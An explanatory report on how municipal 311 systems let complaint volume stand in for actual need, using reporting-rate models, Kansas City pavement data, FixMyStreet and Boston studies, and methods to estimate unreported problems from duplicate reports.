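# Complaint volume as the objective in automated public service dispatch

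## What does it mean for complaint volume to become the objective?

Residents of many North American cities request services and report problems through 311, a non-emergency phone number with a website and app. New York's system receives more than three million reports a year and Chicago's receives between 2.2 and 2.3 million, about problems such as graffiti, rats, dead street lights and potholes. New York has roughly 8,000 miles of streets and 700,000 street trees, and 311 is the primary way its government learns what is wrong with them, according to Garg (2022), in *Auditing and Designing for Equity in Government Service Allocation*.

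Cities have fewer crews than problems, so a person or a system has to decide which problems come first, and reports are the information at hand. Complaint volume becomes the objective when the number of reports, their order of arrival or the speed of closing them determines where crews go, and nobody compares the result with the problems that exist. People report problems at different rates, so the places that get service can differ from the places that need it.

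### One pothole, from occurrence to repair

An incident is a problem that exists whether or not anyone has told the city about it, such as a pothole on a Chicago street. A report is one message to the city about an incident. Here, "complaint" and "service request" mean the same thing as "report".

*Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) models the reporting delay, which is the time from an incident's occurrence to its first report. Each incident has a "birth", when it occurs, which neither the city nor a researcher observes, and a "death", when someone fixes it or the agency stops logging reports about it. Between the two, reports arrive at random at an average of λ per day, called the reporting rate. The average reporting delay is therefore 1/λ days, which is two days when λ is 0.5 and twenty days when λ is 0.05.

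Reporting propensity is how likely people are to report an incident that exists. In the same model, an incident that stays open for T days attracts at least one report with probability 1 − e^(−λT). *Equity in 311 Reporting* (2017) found that propensity in New York varies with residents' characteristics and with their neighborhoods.

The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Audit of 311 Service Request Process* (2026) describes how the city handles a report of a problem such as a pothole. A resident can report it by phone, on the website or app, or through the office of the local alderperson, a member of the city council. The city's software files the report under a predefined category, gives it a tracking number and, for many types of request, sends it automatically to a department. If a neighbor reports the same pothole, the software should merge the duplicate with the original report,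 but it often fails to. Department staff then confirm the problem and decide what to do.

The software tracks each step of the response as a work order. Each type of work order has its own service level agreement (SLA), the city's stated target time for responding. For a sewer cave-in, the target is 20 days for the first work order and 110 days for all of them combined. The request closes when a department closes the last work order.

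Cities sometimes close service requests without making the repair. Chicago marked one pothole request "completed" although road construction had kept the crew from filling the hole. City staff in Kansas City, Missouri, reopen requests that a department closed without doing the work.

Many reports never reach a crew. According to Garg's figures, the forestry unit of New York's parks department received 70,000 to 100,000 reports a year. It inspected about 65 percent of them and issued work orders after about half of those inspections, so roughly one report in three led to scheduled work.

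All of these records start at the first report, so a pothole that nobody reports does not appear in them. A district that sends in few reports may have few potholes or few people who call, and one cannot tell which from the reports alone. Statisticians call this the benchmark problem. Police arrest data have the same defect, since they reflect both the amount of crime and the amount of policing.

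In complaint-based service, a city acts only where someone has asked it to. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the City's Complaint-Based Approach to City Services* (2024) describes how the city's tree crews once worked this way, dealing only with the tree a resident had reported. Proactive service instead follows a schedule or an assessment of need or risk.

### Three ways in which reports become the objective

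Cities want passable streets and safe housing, which are hard to measure. Complaints are easy to count, so they serve as a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that an organization pursues in place of the goal it is meant to track. A specification failure occurs when a system does what its stated objective rewards but the result differs from what its designers wanted. For example, the phone operators, software and crews can all do their jobs properly and still leave the worst street in the city unrepaired.

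"Stated" is a demanding requirement for municipal governments because they often have no written objective. One then has to infer the objective from what the city sorts by, forecasts or rewards.

In the simplest arrangement, a department works through a list of open requests by rule. New York's parks department gives priority to more hazardous types of report, to incidents with more reports and to incidents reported earlier, according to Liu and colleagues. The last two criteria depend directly on how residents behave. If people take three weeks to report a fallen limb, it joins the queue three weeks late. If only one person passes the limb and reports it, it ranks below an identical limb on a busy avenue that many people report. In Chicago, by contrast, repeat reports don't affect how fast a department responds.

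Real queues also do not follow the rule strictly, so arrival order influences when a hazard is inspected but does not fully determine it. *Redesigning Service Level Agreements* (Liu and Garg, 2024) looked at hazards that New York inspected from 2019 to 2023 and found that for around 30 percent of them, inspectors had already visited another hazard that was reported later. Inspectors' locations and schedules also affect the order.

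A city could instead train a model on past reports and send crews where it forecasts the most reports. In the model of Liu and colleagues, the expected number of reports from an area is the number of incidents times the reporting rate times the days each incident stays open. If incidents stay open equally long in two areas, an area with twice the incidents and half the reporting rate produces the same expected total as its neighbor. Even a model that forecasts this total perfectly will treat the two areas alike, because it is trained to predict reports rather than incidents.

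Most documented cases, however, are rule-based queues, and machine-learned dispatch is rarer. Cities that apply machine learning to reports mostly use it for intake. In the Dutch municipality of Zaanstad, a model uses the text of each report to assign a category and a department, and staff take over when its certainty is below 40 percent, according to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Public space reports* (2024). *AI Appeals Processor* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) describes a similar classifier for Russian-language appeals to government, with an operator checking every prediction. New York's 311 app tries to match a resident's photo to a type of request. An error in any of these systems can delay a report, but none of them sets the order in which crews fill potholes.

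New York's public inventory of algorithmic tools suggests the same conclusion. Nineteen agencies disclosed 86 tools for 2025, according to the NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026). The departments responsible for parks, buildings, housing preservation and sanitation disclosed none, and the transportation department disclosed one. This evidence is not conclusive, because the law covers only tools that use machine learning or similar analysis, help to make decisions and materially affect the public, and critics call the list imperfect, according to Route Fifty's *How NYC government is using AI* (2026).

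One child welfare tool in the inventory comes close to predicting reports. The Administration for Children's Services forecasts its caseload for the next twelve months from past caseloads, and uses the forecast to assign new social workers to boroughs. Calls to a state register trigger investigations, so the forecast reflects who calls as well as which children are in danger. Caseload may well be the right target for staffing, because the social workers handle the cases the agency opens, but the forecast would be a poor guide to where children are at risk.

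*Scaling the Queue* (2026) proposes a learned dispatch system for complaints to New York's Department of Buildings. Software agents would choose one of four actions for each complaint: escalate, batch, defer or inspect now. In the paper's analysis, recurring complaints and neighborhood statistics predicted violations better than raw complaint volume did.

Reports can also become the objective when managers judge a department by how it handles them. Liu and Garg write a service level agreement as Pr(T ≤ z) ≥ β, which means the city promises that the response time T will be at most z days in at least a share β of cases. San Francisco and Philadelphia aim to repair 90 percent of potholes within 3 days. Vaing (2024) showed in *Public Works and 311* that San Francisco's public works department reviews street cleaning by request volume and by response time against a 48-hour target. The City of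 Dallas' *Audit of Communications & Customer Experience/311 Service Level Agreements* found that the city's transportation and public works department met its agreed response times for 91 percent of requests.

T is measured from the time of the report, so a pothole that nobody reports is never counted as late, and a district whose residents never call cannot lower a department's score. Choosing the target carefully does not fix this. Houston sets each SLA at a level that departments can meet 90 percent of the time, judging by past performance, which makes the target achievable but also builds past allocations into it.

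Such targets may have little influence on crews. New York promises to respond to illegal tree damage within 8 days and to hazards within 14, yet its inspectors generally reach the hazards sooner. Parks staff told Liu and Garg that the published targets were too inaccurate to guide operations. A published target is therefore weak evidence that a department works toward it, and it matters whether anyone's budget or standing depends on the number. If so, Goodhart's law becomes relevant. It holds that a measure tends to track its goal less well once people use it as a target.

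### Two districts and forty repairs

In a hypothetical city, two districts, East and West, each have 100 equally bad potholes. Residents report 60 of the potholes in East and 20 in West, so reporting propensity is 0.6 in East and 0.2 in West. The city can afford 40 repairs.

If the city divides its 40 repairs in proportion to reports, East gets 40 × 60/80 = 30 and West gets 10. An auditor who had only the 311 request data would find no disparity, because the city repairs half of the reported potholes in each district. But it fills 30 percent of all potholes in East and only 10 percent in West.

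Ranking potholes by their number of reports widens the gap. Suppose reports arrive at random, as in the model of Liu and colleagues, and every pothole has been open equally long. Given the propensities, about 23 potholes in East would then have two or more reports, compared with about 2 in West. The city repairs those first and chooses its remaining repairs at random from potholes with a single report. East ends up with about 33 repairs and West with 7.

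To correct for differences in reporting, the city divides each district's number of reports by its reporting propensity. That gives 60/0.6 = 100 potholes in East and 20/0.2 = 100 in West, so the city splits the 40 repairs evenly.

| | East | West |
|---|---|---|
| Potholes that exist | 100 | 100 |
| Potholes that residents report | 60 | 20 |
| Repairs, in proportion to reports | 30 | 10 |
| Repairs, ranked by number of reports | about 33 | about 7 |
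| Repairs, after dividing by propensity | 20 | 20 |

The correction depends on West's reporting propensity, which the city does not know. If the city wrongly assumes a propensity of 0.4, it will estimate that West has 50 potholes and send about 13 repairs instead of 20. Even with the right figure, 20 repairs would cover every pothole that West has reported, so with any fewer reports, crews would have to search for unreported potholes.

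The 30–10 split could be blamed on the data or on the objective. If West's residents reported potholes as often as East's, the same proportional rule would give each area 20 repairs. The city could also have reached 20 and 20 with the existing reports, by aiming at estimated potholes instead of reported ones. But blaming the objective requires the city to say what it wants instead. Equal repairs are the obvious answer only because we assumed the potholes are equally bad. If East's streets carried three times the traffic, 30 and 10 might be defensible, and part of the difference in reports would be information about need.

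The budget also limits which complaints get a response. In New York, requests for tree inspections far exceed what the parks department can handle. Inspectors get to most reported hazards but few of the complaints about roots, sewers and sidewalks. A larger budget would let them get to more. In the example, 80 repairs would cover every reported pothole in both districts, but East would still have 40 open holes and West 80, and more money for repairs would achieve nothing until someone found them. For any real city whose crews follow complaints, we therefore need to ask whether a different result would have required changing the data, the objective or the budget.

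## Who reports problems to the city, and which problems?

The example of East and West assumed that residents of one district report potholes three times as often as residents of the other. Reporting rates also differ within real cities. Boston logged about 42 requests per 100 people in 2023, and the rate tended to be higher in neighborhoods with higher incomes and in those with a larger white share of the population, according to the Rappaport Institute's *311 Usage and Civic Engagement in Boston* (2026). Each additional $1,000 of median neighborhood income was associated with 0.20 more requests per 100 people, so a difference of $50,000 would correspond to about ten more.

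Requests per person, though, can't show who under-reports without a separate record of the problems themselves, and Boston's count includes cases opened by city employees. Comparisons over time are also difficult. In *Characteristic NYC Neighborhood Complaints*, Healy (2026) assembled about 43 million New York requests from 2010 to 2025. He warned that the city had changed its categories during that period, that a web portal had made complaining easier, and that some residents complain a great deal.

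### Streets in Kansas City

Kontokosta and Hong (2021), in *Bias in smart city governance*, found such a record in Kansas City, Missouri, where public works staff inspect the pavement and score it from 0 to 100. A newly paved street scores 100, and a street between 40 and 65 needs resurfacing. The researchers combined the scores of 29,884 street segments with 311 requests from 2014 to 2017 and 21,046 responses to a survey about satisfaction with city services. They divided the city into 500-by-500-meter squares and treated each as a neighborhood.

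For each square they calculated E, the number of street complaints one would expect from the state of its pavement:

E = 0.0036 × (100 − S)/100 × L × H

S is the average pavement score, L the miles of street and H the number of parcels of land. The constant 0.0036 is the citywide average number of street complaints per mile per parcel. If two squares have the same L and H but one scores 40 and the other 70, the first has twice the expected complaints, because its score is 60 points below 100 and the other's is 30 points below. The researchers divided the actual number of complaints, A, by the expected number, E. They called a square under-reporting if the result was below 1 and over-reporting if it was above 1.

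| | Under-reporting squares | Over-reporting squares |
|---|---|---|
| Number of squares | 407 | 583 |
| Median income | $35,626 | $76,768 |
| White residents | 34% | 80% |
| Black residents | 55% | 11% |
| Households in poverty | 26% | 8% |
| Average pavement score | 43 | 68 |
| Satisfaction with street maintenance, out of 5 | 2.15 | 2.91 |

The study gives the first pavement score as 48 in its text and 43 in its table. With either score, residents of the under-reporting squares had clearly worse streets and were less satisfied with them, yet they complained less than would be expected from the pavement's condition.

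This is better evidence than requests per person, but the formula's cutoff of 1 means little in itself. A square with a score of 60 and exactly the citywide average complaint rate gets a result of 1/0.4 = 2.5, which counts as "over-reporting". The results can be used to rank neighborhoods, but not to establish that residents anywhere complain too much.

E also grows with L × H, so a square with twice the streets and twice the parcels has four times the expected complaints. Densely built neighborhoods therefore fall below 1 more easily. Multiplying streets by parcels also makes the gap in reporting look much larger. In 2017, under-reporting squares averaged 2.51 pothole complaints and over-reporting squares averaged 3.10, about a quarter more. Per mile per parcel, the study's figures are 0.0056 and 0.058, a tenfold gap.

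Another problem is that the pavement scores date from 2018, after the complaints. If complaints led the city to repave some streets, good pavement in the over-reporting squares is partly a result of complaining, and the comparison understates how much those residents had to complain about.

Still, more than one method supports the finding about income. In 2025, *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks* combined New York's 311 reports with government inspectors' ratings of streets, parks and other things, and inferred lower reporting among groups that earlier research had also found to under-report. The study used 9.6 million reports and a million ratings across 139 types of incident, and higher-income neighborhoods reported more readily, according to *Scaling the Queue*. Duplicate reports about New York's trees make it possible to estimate reporting rates, which also show socioeconomic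 gaps.

Some earlier research avoided the need for inspections by assuming that road problems occur equally everywhere. Kontokosta and Hong report that Cavallo, Lynch and Scull (2014) made this assumption for New York, San Francisco and Washington, and found that lower-income, elderly, Black and Hispanic residents of New York were less likely to report road problems. The assumption would have been wrong in Kansas City, because poorer areas there had worse pavement.

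### Three ways to share out pothole repairs

Kontokosta and Hong compared three rules for distributing about 1,665 pothole repairs, using data from 2017. The first rule allocates repairs by the number of pothole complaints, and the second by the pavement score. The third multiplies each square's pothole complaints by E/A, so that a complaint from an under-reporting square counts for more. The table groups the city's neighborhoods into quarters by income.

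| | Poorest quarter | Second | Third | Richest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median income | $25,738 | $42,977 | $59,492 | $97,885 |
| Average pavement score | 49.8 | 48.9 | 54.3 | 59.2 |
| Repairs, by complaints | 413 | 453 | 397 | 401 |
| Repairs, by pavement score | 543 | 425 | 378 | 319 |
| Repairs, by adjusted complaints | 626 | 395 | 323 | 320 |
| Potholes actually fixed per mile | 0.022 | 0.034 | 0.041 | 0.016 |

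The poorest quarter would get 25 percent of the repairs under the first rule, 33 percent under the second and 38 percent under the third. Kontokosta and Hong conclude that using adjusted complaints distributes repairs most equitably.

Part of that result is built into the arithmetic. Suppose a share p of a square's A street complaints are about potholes, which makes p × A pothole complaints. The adjusted number is then p × A × E/A, which equals p × E. The number of complaints cancels, leaving the pavement score, the size of the square and the share of complaints about potholes. The allocation favors squares with bad pavement because E includes the pavement score. Nobody counted the potholes, and the allocation is not separate evidence that those squares have more of them.

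The cancellation is not exact, because A covers four years and the pothole complaints cover only one, so the method still has some practical use. A city could calculate E/A once and apply it to each day's complaints, so that it could find new potholes long before the next inspection. It would still need inspections to calculate E, and would need to repeat them as streets and habits changed. The adjusted rule also gives the poorest quarter 15 percent more repairs than the pavement scores do, so it may overcorrect by the city's own measure.

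The potholes that crews actually fixed are awkward for a simple account in which repairs follow complaints. The poorest quarter got few repairs for the state of its streets, as Kontokosta and Hong point out, but the richest quarter got the fewest per mile. It did so although the complaint rule would have given it more repairs per mile than the poorest. Dividing actual repairs by the number that the pavement scores would justify leaves the richest quarter last and the third quarter first. (The actual figures per mile are 30 to 80 times smaller than the expected ones, so only the comparison between quarters is usable.)

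Crews fixed 644 potholes in the under-reporting squares and 985 (958 according to the text) in the over-reporting ones. The median repair took four days in both groups, so Kansas City did not respond more slowly to complaints from poor neighborhoods. Any disadvantage came from potholes that nobody reported. About 19 percent of complaints from over-reporting squares were duplicates or concerned roads outside the city's responsibility, compared with less than 4 percent in the other group. A city that ranked potholes by number of reports would have given higher priority to those with duplicate complaints.

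### Richer areas report streets, poorer areas report buildings

Residents of the neighborhoods that reported few street problems often complained about other things. In Kansas City's over-reporting squares, nuisances involving sidewalks, trash, trees and the like made up more than 51 percent of complaints. Residents of the under-reporting squares mainly reported threats to public safety, especially the condition of properties. The share of complaints about public infrastructure rose with income, while the share about property violations fell.

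Kontokosta and Hong's explanation is that people ration their complaints, so someone who lives next to a collapsing house calls about the house but not the pothole. However, differences in need could produce much the same pattern without any rationing, since under-reporting squares had an average of 3.21 officially dangerous buildings, compared with 0.09 in over-reporting squares.

Using shares makes it harder to choose between the two accounts. If a neighborhood sends in 20 complaints about streets and 20 about properties, streets make up half of the total. If the property complaints rise to 80, the share for streets falls to a fifth, although residents report their streets as often as before. The formula for E uses numbers of complaints rather than shares, so it still shows a shortfall for streets, but it cannot show whether the worse problems caused it.

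Britain has a similar reversal. FixMyStreet, a website run by the charity mySociety, forwards residents' reports to the responsible local council. In *Dog fouling and potholes*, Matthews, Parsons and colleagues (2022) analyzed 497,471 reports from England, Scotland and Wales between 2011 and 2015, across 37,157 small areas. They related the number of reports to an index of deprivation based on income and employment, controlling for population, age, internet access and other factors.

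Near the average level of deprivation, an increase of one standard deviation in deprivation went with 8 percent fewer reports about roads and 45 percent more about what the researchers call environmental health, which includes litter, dumped rubbish and dog fouling. Environmental health reports fell in the most deprived areas, but this probably does not mean those areas are clean. An English survey found more dog fouling in more deprived neighborhoods, while FixMyStreet reports of it peaked at middling levels of deprivation.

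*Equity in 311 Reporting* suggests that poor tenants without heating are not among the most persistent callers, even though their problem is serious. The researchers trained a model to predict whether New York would find a heating or hot water violation in a building, using features such as its age, value and boiler. In the winter of 2016–17, 19,317 apartment buildings had a predicted violation but no complaint, and 7,498 had a complaint but no predicted violation. The first group was in neighborhoods with lower rents and incomes, more unemployment and more people with limited English.

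This evidence is weaker than the Kansas City pavement scores because the model was accurate only about 75 percent of the time. At that rate it would misclassify about 35,000 of the 140,000 buildings, which is more than the total number of mismatches. Many of the "silent" buildings may have had working boilers. The differences between neighborhoods would still need an explanation unless the model's errors also varied with income, which is possible.

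Race does not have a uniform effect either. In *From Political to Material Inequality*, Levine and Gershenson (2014) found that Boston neighborhoods with many first-generation immigrants requested fewer services relative to need, while requests rose sharply with the concentration of African Americans. Kontokosta and Hong cite this study as evidence that certain racial groups report less, which does not fit its result for African Americans. The under-reporting squares in their own study had a Black majority, but that study looked at streets in another city.

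A city therefore cannot correct its counts by assuming that each neighborhood is equally likely to report every kind of problem. In Kansas City, giving more weight to all complaints from the poorer squares would help correct the pothole counts, because those squares seem to under-report potholes. But it would also inflate their counts of property complaints, which nobody has shown to be too low.

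### Need, awareness and expectations

Political scientists debated who contacts city hall long before 311 existed. Jones, Greenberg, Kaufman and Drew (1977) studied Detroit and proposed that residents of better-off neighborhoods need less help but know more about how to get it. Contact should therefore be highest in the neighborhoods in the middle.

Suppose, for example, that a neighborhood's well-being is w, on a scale from 0 to 1, its need is 1 − w, and its awareness is w. If contacting the city requires both need and awareness, the frequency of contact is w(1 − w), which peaks at w = 0.5. A poor neighborhood at w = 0.2 and a rich one at w = 0.8 would both have a frequency of 0.16, although the poor one has four times the need.

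Other researchers found no peak. Vedlitz, Dyer and Durand (1980) reported that contact fell steadily as well-being rose in Detroit and Houston, and Sharp (1984) found the same in Kansas City. The explanation for Kansas City was that its single complaint office made awareness about equal everywhere. If awareness is constant in the calculation, only 1 − w varies, and the poorest neighborhoods call the most. One might expect 311 to have this effect in every city because it is a single number for everything.

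Kontokosta and Hong's results from the same city, nearly four decades later, suggest that a well-known phone number removes one obstacle to reporting but leaves others. Complaints about property conditions still became relatively less common as income rose, as Sharp's account would predict, but complaints about streets became more common.

Snow falls on rich and poor streets alike, so comparing requests for snow removal is one way to hold need constant. Matthews and colleagues report that Feigenbaum and Hall (2015) found that a 10 percent increase in income per person predicted 3 percent more of these requests in Boston. Some of this modest gap may still reflect need, because car owners have more use for a plowed street.

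Language and technology could explain part of the rest. The low number of requests from immigrant areas in Boston and the limited English in New York's silent buildings fit this explanation. *FixMyStreet Brussels*, by Pak, Chua and Vande Moere, analyzed 30,041 reports from the Brussels version of FixMyStreet and found that use varied between the city's ethnically diverse districts. KU Leuven's *The Socio-Demographic Inequality of Crowdsourced Civic Participation* summarizes the study's conclusion that such platforms tend to marginalize low-income and ethnically diverse communities. The study compared reports with social indicators, not with the number of broken pavements in each district, so the size of the gap in propensity to report is unknown.

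A later Innoviris policy brief, *FixMyStreet! Making citizens' digital participation work for a better Brussels*, attributes the differences mainly to digital literacy, socio-economic conditions and expectations. Technology can also narrow such gaps. Matthews and colleagues report that Xu and Tang (2020) found a smartphone app led to faster reporting and quicker responses in poorer neighborhoods after a hurricane cut the power in Tallahassee, Florida.

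Expectations are harder to measure. Kontokosta and Hong give the example of a tenant who is used to rodents and so is less likely to complain than someone seeing one at home for the first time. They interpret their own results this way because residents of the over-reporting squares complained a lot about their streets, even though the streets were in fairly good condition and the residents were relatively satisfied with them. But the satisfaction score was 2.91 out of 5, just below the midpoint of the scale, so these residents may simply have been unhappy with their streets and thought it worthwhile to call. In San Francisco, Wu (2020) found that frequent users of 311 were less satisfied.

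Whether people think calling is worthwhile depends on trust, though the evidence for this is mostly indirect. In Houston, the affluent Greater Heights neighborhood produced the most 311 complaints in 2021, for the ninth year in a row. *On Improving Neighborhoods Somewhat* recounts a suggestion by Daniel O'Brien, who has studied Boston's 311 system for years, that residents of such places may trust the system more, while disadvantaged communities may not believe that the government will come and fix things. Michener (2013) found that people stop engaging once disorder in their neighborhood passes a threshold. But people whose first report gets a quick repair are more likely to report again.

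Problems of awareness, expectations and trust need different remedies. A translated app would help someone who doesn't know how to report a broken streetlight, but not someone who reported three and saw none of them fixed. The studies rarely measure more than one of these causes at a time, so they don't show how much each contributes.

### People mostly report what is near their homes

Research on Boston has gone furthest in linking reports to the people who made them. About four of every five reports concern a place within 150 meters of the reporter's home, according to O'Brien, Offenhuber and colleagues, in *How Citizen Attachment to Neighborhoods Helps to Improve Municipal Services and Public Spaces*. The researchers combined a survey of 311 users with the users' reporting histories and public voting records. People more attached to their own area made more reports there and reported problems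 across more of it. In O'Brien (2017), *Interpreting 311 Reports*, voting and civic activities predicted only reports about places outside the reporter's home area, such as those around a workplace.

*Caring about the community, counteracting disorder* (O'Brien, Gordon and Baldwin, 2014) reports an earlier survey that asked 660 Boston users why they contacted the city. Improving the community was the strongest motive, at 4.32 out of 5, followed by enforcing local norms at 3.41. Protecting property values came last, at 2.52. Users who saw their neighbors as trustworthy and close-knit made fewer calls, perhaps because they could resolve some problems among themselves. If so, a low call count can also come from a neighborhood that works well.

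Only 21 percent of the people invited to take the survey responded. Of those, 80 percent were white and nearly three-quarters had at least a bachelor's degree. All of them had already used 311, so their answers explain why some users report more than others, but not why most residents never call.

O'Brien also tested whether attachment could increase reporting. Some areas of Boston received a message about their own neighborhood, and others received one about the whole city. In four of five sets of three areas, reports increased most between spring 2011 and spring 2012 where the neighborhood message was sent. The sample is small, but the result favors flyers that name the neighborhood, and these flyers cost little.

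If people report problems outside their homes, a pothole on a road without houses has few potential reporters, however many cars hit it. In Britain, however, Matthews and colleagues found more FixMyStreet reports in areas with railway stations and many registered companies, and more reports about road safety near schools. People also seem to report problems along their daily routes, although the data do not show where the reporters live.

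### A small number of people send many of the reports

About 8 percent of Boston's population used 311 in a year, and about 4 percent reported a problem in a public space, according to a lecture O'Brien gave at the Santa Fe Institute. Most of that 4 percent reported only once. Among the survey respondents who reported a public problem in 2012, 9 percent made ten or more such reports and one person made 348. On FixMyStreet, a tenth of users account for more than 60 percent of reports.

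A neighborhood's count can thus depend on whether one such person lives there. White and Trump (2017) found a sign of this in *What 311 Calls (Cannot) Tell Us about Political Engagement*, which compared New York's 311 calls from 2010 to 2014 with other kinds of participation. Neighborhoods with many calls did not have higher voter turnout or return more census forms, but they did give more money to politicians. White and Trump pointed out that a person can vote only once per election but can donate or call as often as they like. A few very active people may therefore explain both the calls and the donations, though the study had no data on individuals to confirm it.

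The 2017 article describes very little correlation between calls and turnout, while White and Trump's 2018 account of the same work, *The Promises and Pitfalls of 311 Data*, calls the relationship negative. In Boston, by contrast, Alper and Eisenson (2025), in *Digital Service Delivery for Stronger Communities*, found that neighborhoods with more 311 requests were more civically engaged. Complaint counts are at best an unreliable guide to how engaged a community is, so a city should not read a low count as indifference.

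In Britain, frequent reporters made reporting more equal between richer and poorer areas. Matthews and colleagues repeated their analysis counting only one report per area from anyone who had made more than ten, which removed about 36 percent of all reports. The number of reports then fell steadily as deprivation rose, whereas in the full data it rose slightly before falling in the most deprived areas. Both effects were small, at about 3 percent per standard deviation, and the full model explained only 8 percent of the variation between areas.

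A city that limits reports per person to stop a few people from dominating the queue could therefore lose its main source of reports from some poor neighborhoods. Matthews and colleagues cite other research that found many frequent reporters in deprived areas are women.

In a survey of FixMyStreet users, 64 percent were men, the average age was 55, and 2 percent belonged to ethnic minorities, compared with 14 percent of the British population. Women made 28 percent of reports on the public website but 42 percent where a council used the software as its own reporting system. Roughly speaking, men tend to report problems that people notice while driving, and women tend to report those noticed while walking. The choice of channel can therefore change which problems a council hears about, even if street conditions stay the same.

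### Unequal reports and unequal repairs

Unequal reporting need not produce unequal service, because the outcome also depends on how the government uses the input. The World Bank describes several cases of digital participation in which participants differed from the rest of the population, yet the benefits did not go mainly to people like them. In the Brazilian state of Rio Grande do Sul, online and offline voters on public budgets had different backgrounds, but this did not affect which types of projects won, because the rules favored poorer areas.

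The reverse happened with Boston's sidewalks, which fared better in whiter areas than reports from those areas would explain. *Where the Sidewalk Ends* (De Benedictis-Kessner, 2023) uses city inspections from 2012 and 2015 that scored 24,527 stretches of sidewalk from 0 to 100. The average score rose by 1.6 points in neighborhoods with an above-median share of white residents and fell by 0.9 in the others. The difference by race remained after the study accounted for the sidewalks' condition in 2012, but the difference by income disappeared.

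Whiter and wealthier neighborhoods also requested more sidewalk repairs. But sidewalks in whiter areas improved whether or not anyone had requested repairs, while those in less white areas improved mainly where residents had made requests, and caught up with the whiter areas only on streets with at least three requests. These are averages, and race and requests together explained less than 1 percent of the variation between streets.

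City employees may account for part of the difference. When Boston's crews fulfill a request, they often fix other problems they notice nearby and log those repairs in the 311 system. Whiter neighborhoods averaged 19 of these employee-initiated records for sidewalks, and the others averaged 16. Residents of the less white neighborhoods could probably have gotten more repairs by making more requests, but they would have had to ask for work that the city did elsewhere without being asked.

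## How can a city estimate the problems nobody reported?

Kansas City's pavement scores allowed complaints about streets to be compared with the streets' condition. Most of the problems that residents report have no such record. For example, nobody checks the radiators in every New York apartment each winter. To estimate the unreported problems, a city therefore usually has to start from the reports it receives.

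A city cannot tell how many problems occurred just by counting the reported ones, because reporting rates can differ between neighborhoods. Suppose that problems in two neighborhoods last 20 days each, whether or not anyone reports them. In the first neighborhood 100 problems occur, and each attracts an average of 0.05 reports a day. The chance that a problem is reported at least once is 1 − e^(−0.05 × 20), or 63 percent, so the city hears about 63 problems. In the second neighborhood 73 problems occur, and each attracts an average of 0.1 reports a day. The chance of at least one report is 86 percent, so the city also hears about 63 problems there. The two neighborhoods look identical in the city's records, although the first has over a third more problems.

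Liu and colleagues prove that this holds in general. Let Λ be the rate at which incidents occur, λ the reporting rate, and F the distribution of the time that incidents stay open. The city then learns of distinct incidents at the rate

Λ′ = Λ × [1 − ∫ e^(−λt) dF(t)]

The part in brackets is the share of incidents that attract at least one report. A count of distinct incidents measures only Λ′, and many combinations of Λ and λ produce the same Λ′. More years of data would make the estimate of Λ′ more precise but would not separate Λ from λ.

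### What duplicate reports add

Duplicate reports contain information about how many problems went unreported, but a count of distinct incidents leaves them out. Statisticians use a similar idea to estimate how many species nobody has seen yet. If almost every new sighting is of a species already on the list, few species are probably left to find.

Liu and colleagues apply the idea to one incident at a time. After the first report of a broken tree limb, they count further reports until an inspector visits, the department issues a work order or 100 days pass. Because the first report establishes that the limb is broken, the number of further reports depends on how readily people report it, not on how often limbs break. If reports arrive independently and at a constant average rate, the average wait for the first report is the same as the average wait between later ones.

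In mathematical terms, the number of later reports M about an incident observed from time s to time e follows a Poisson distribution:

Pr(M = m) = [λ(e − s)]^m × e^(−λ(e − s)) / m!

The value of λ that makes the data most likely is the total number of later reports divided by the total number of days observed:

λ̂ = Σ Mᵢ / Σ (eᵢ − sᵢ)

Suppose residents report three similar tree limbs. The first gets three more reports in the next 10 days, the second gets none in 15 days, and the third gets two in 25 days. That makes 5 later reports over 50 observed days, or 0.1 a day. The mean reporting delay is therefore 1/0.1 = 10 days.

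The estimate excludes first reports but includes the limb with no later reports, and both choices affect the result. Including the three first reports would give 8/50 = 0.16 reports a day and a delay of about six days, which is too short because every limb in the data has a first report by definition. Dropping the limb with no later reports would give 5/35 reports a day, or a delay of seven days.

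Stopping the clock at the last report also makes the estimated reporting rate too high. When Liu and colleagues simulated incidents with a true rate of 2 reports a day, this mistake produced estimates above 8.5. The correct version gave about 2 regardless of how often incidents occurred. Dividing the number of reports by the length of the whole period gave estimates from 1.2 to 6.0, because the result rose with the number of incidents.

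Cities may inspect a limb sooner if many people report it, which ends the observation period early for those limbs. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate of λ remains valid as long as the decision to inspect depends only on the reports that have already arrived. The likelihood of the data then splits into the Poisson formula above and a second factor that does not contain λ. Inspectors reach some incidents within a day and others after a year, so without the proof, the researchers would have had to end every observation period after less than a day.

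A city that knows λ would also need to know how long unreported problems last to work out reporting propensities and correct its counts, as in the example of East and West. The city has no record of such problems. Liu and colleagues instead estimate reporting delays, which do not depend on how long problems last.

### Reporting delays for New York's trees

The researchers used 223,416 requests about New York's street trees, made between June 2017 and June 2020. The parks department identified duplicates only among the 63 percent it inspected. After removing incomplete records and repeat reports by the same caller, the researchers had 81,638 incidents.

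The model sets the reporting rate to λ = exp(α + β·θ), where θ describes the incident's category and borough, the tree's size and condition, and the inspector's risk score from 0 to 12. It also includes a "zero-inflation" term, because most incidents had no later reports. This term assumes that some incidents can never attract a second report, perhaps because the request is personal or an official has marked the site as already reported. The model estimated the share of such incidents at 66 percent.

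| Type of incident | Condition of the tree | Risk score | Mean delay in Manhattan (days) | Mean delay in Queens (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Poor | 12 | 2.2 | 4.3 |
| Illegal damage | Poor | 9 | 15.9 | 30.7 |
| Problem with roots, sewer or sidewalk | Fair | 5 | 111.3 | 221.2 |

For the Manhattan hazard, the calculation adds −3.229 for the baseline, 1.418 for a hazard, 0.438 for Manhattan and 0.607 for the risk score. The sum is −0.766, so the rate is e^(−0.766) = 0.46 reports a day and the delay is 2.2 days. For Queens, −0.249 replaces 0.438, which roughly halves the rate and so doubles the delay. The model applies the same borough figures to every kind of incident, so the doubling in all three rows of the table is a single finding.

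The differences between incident types are plausible. Residents report hazards at about 3.3 times the rate for illegal tree damage, and root problems are often underground, where few people notice them.

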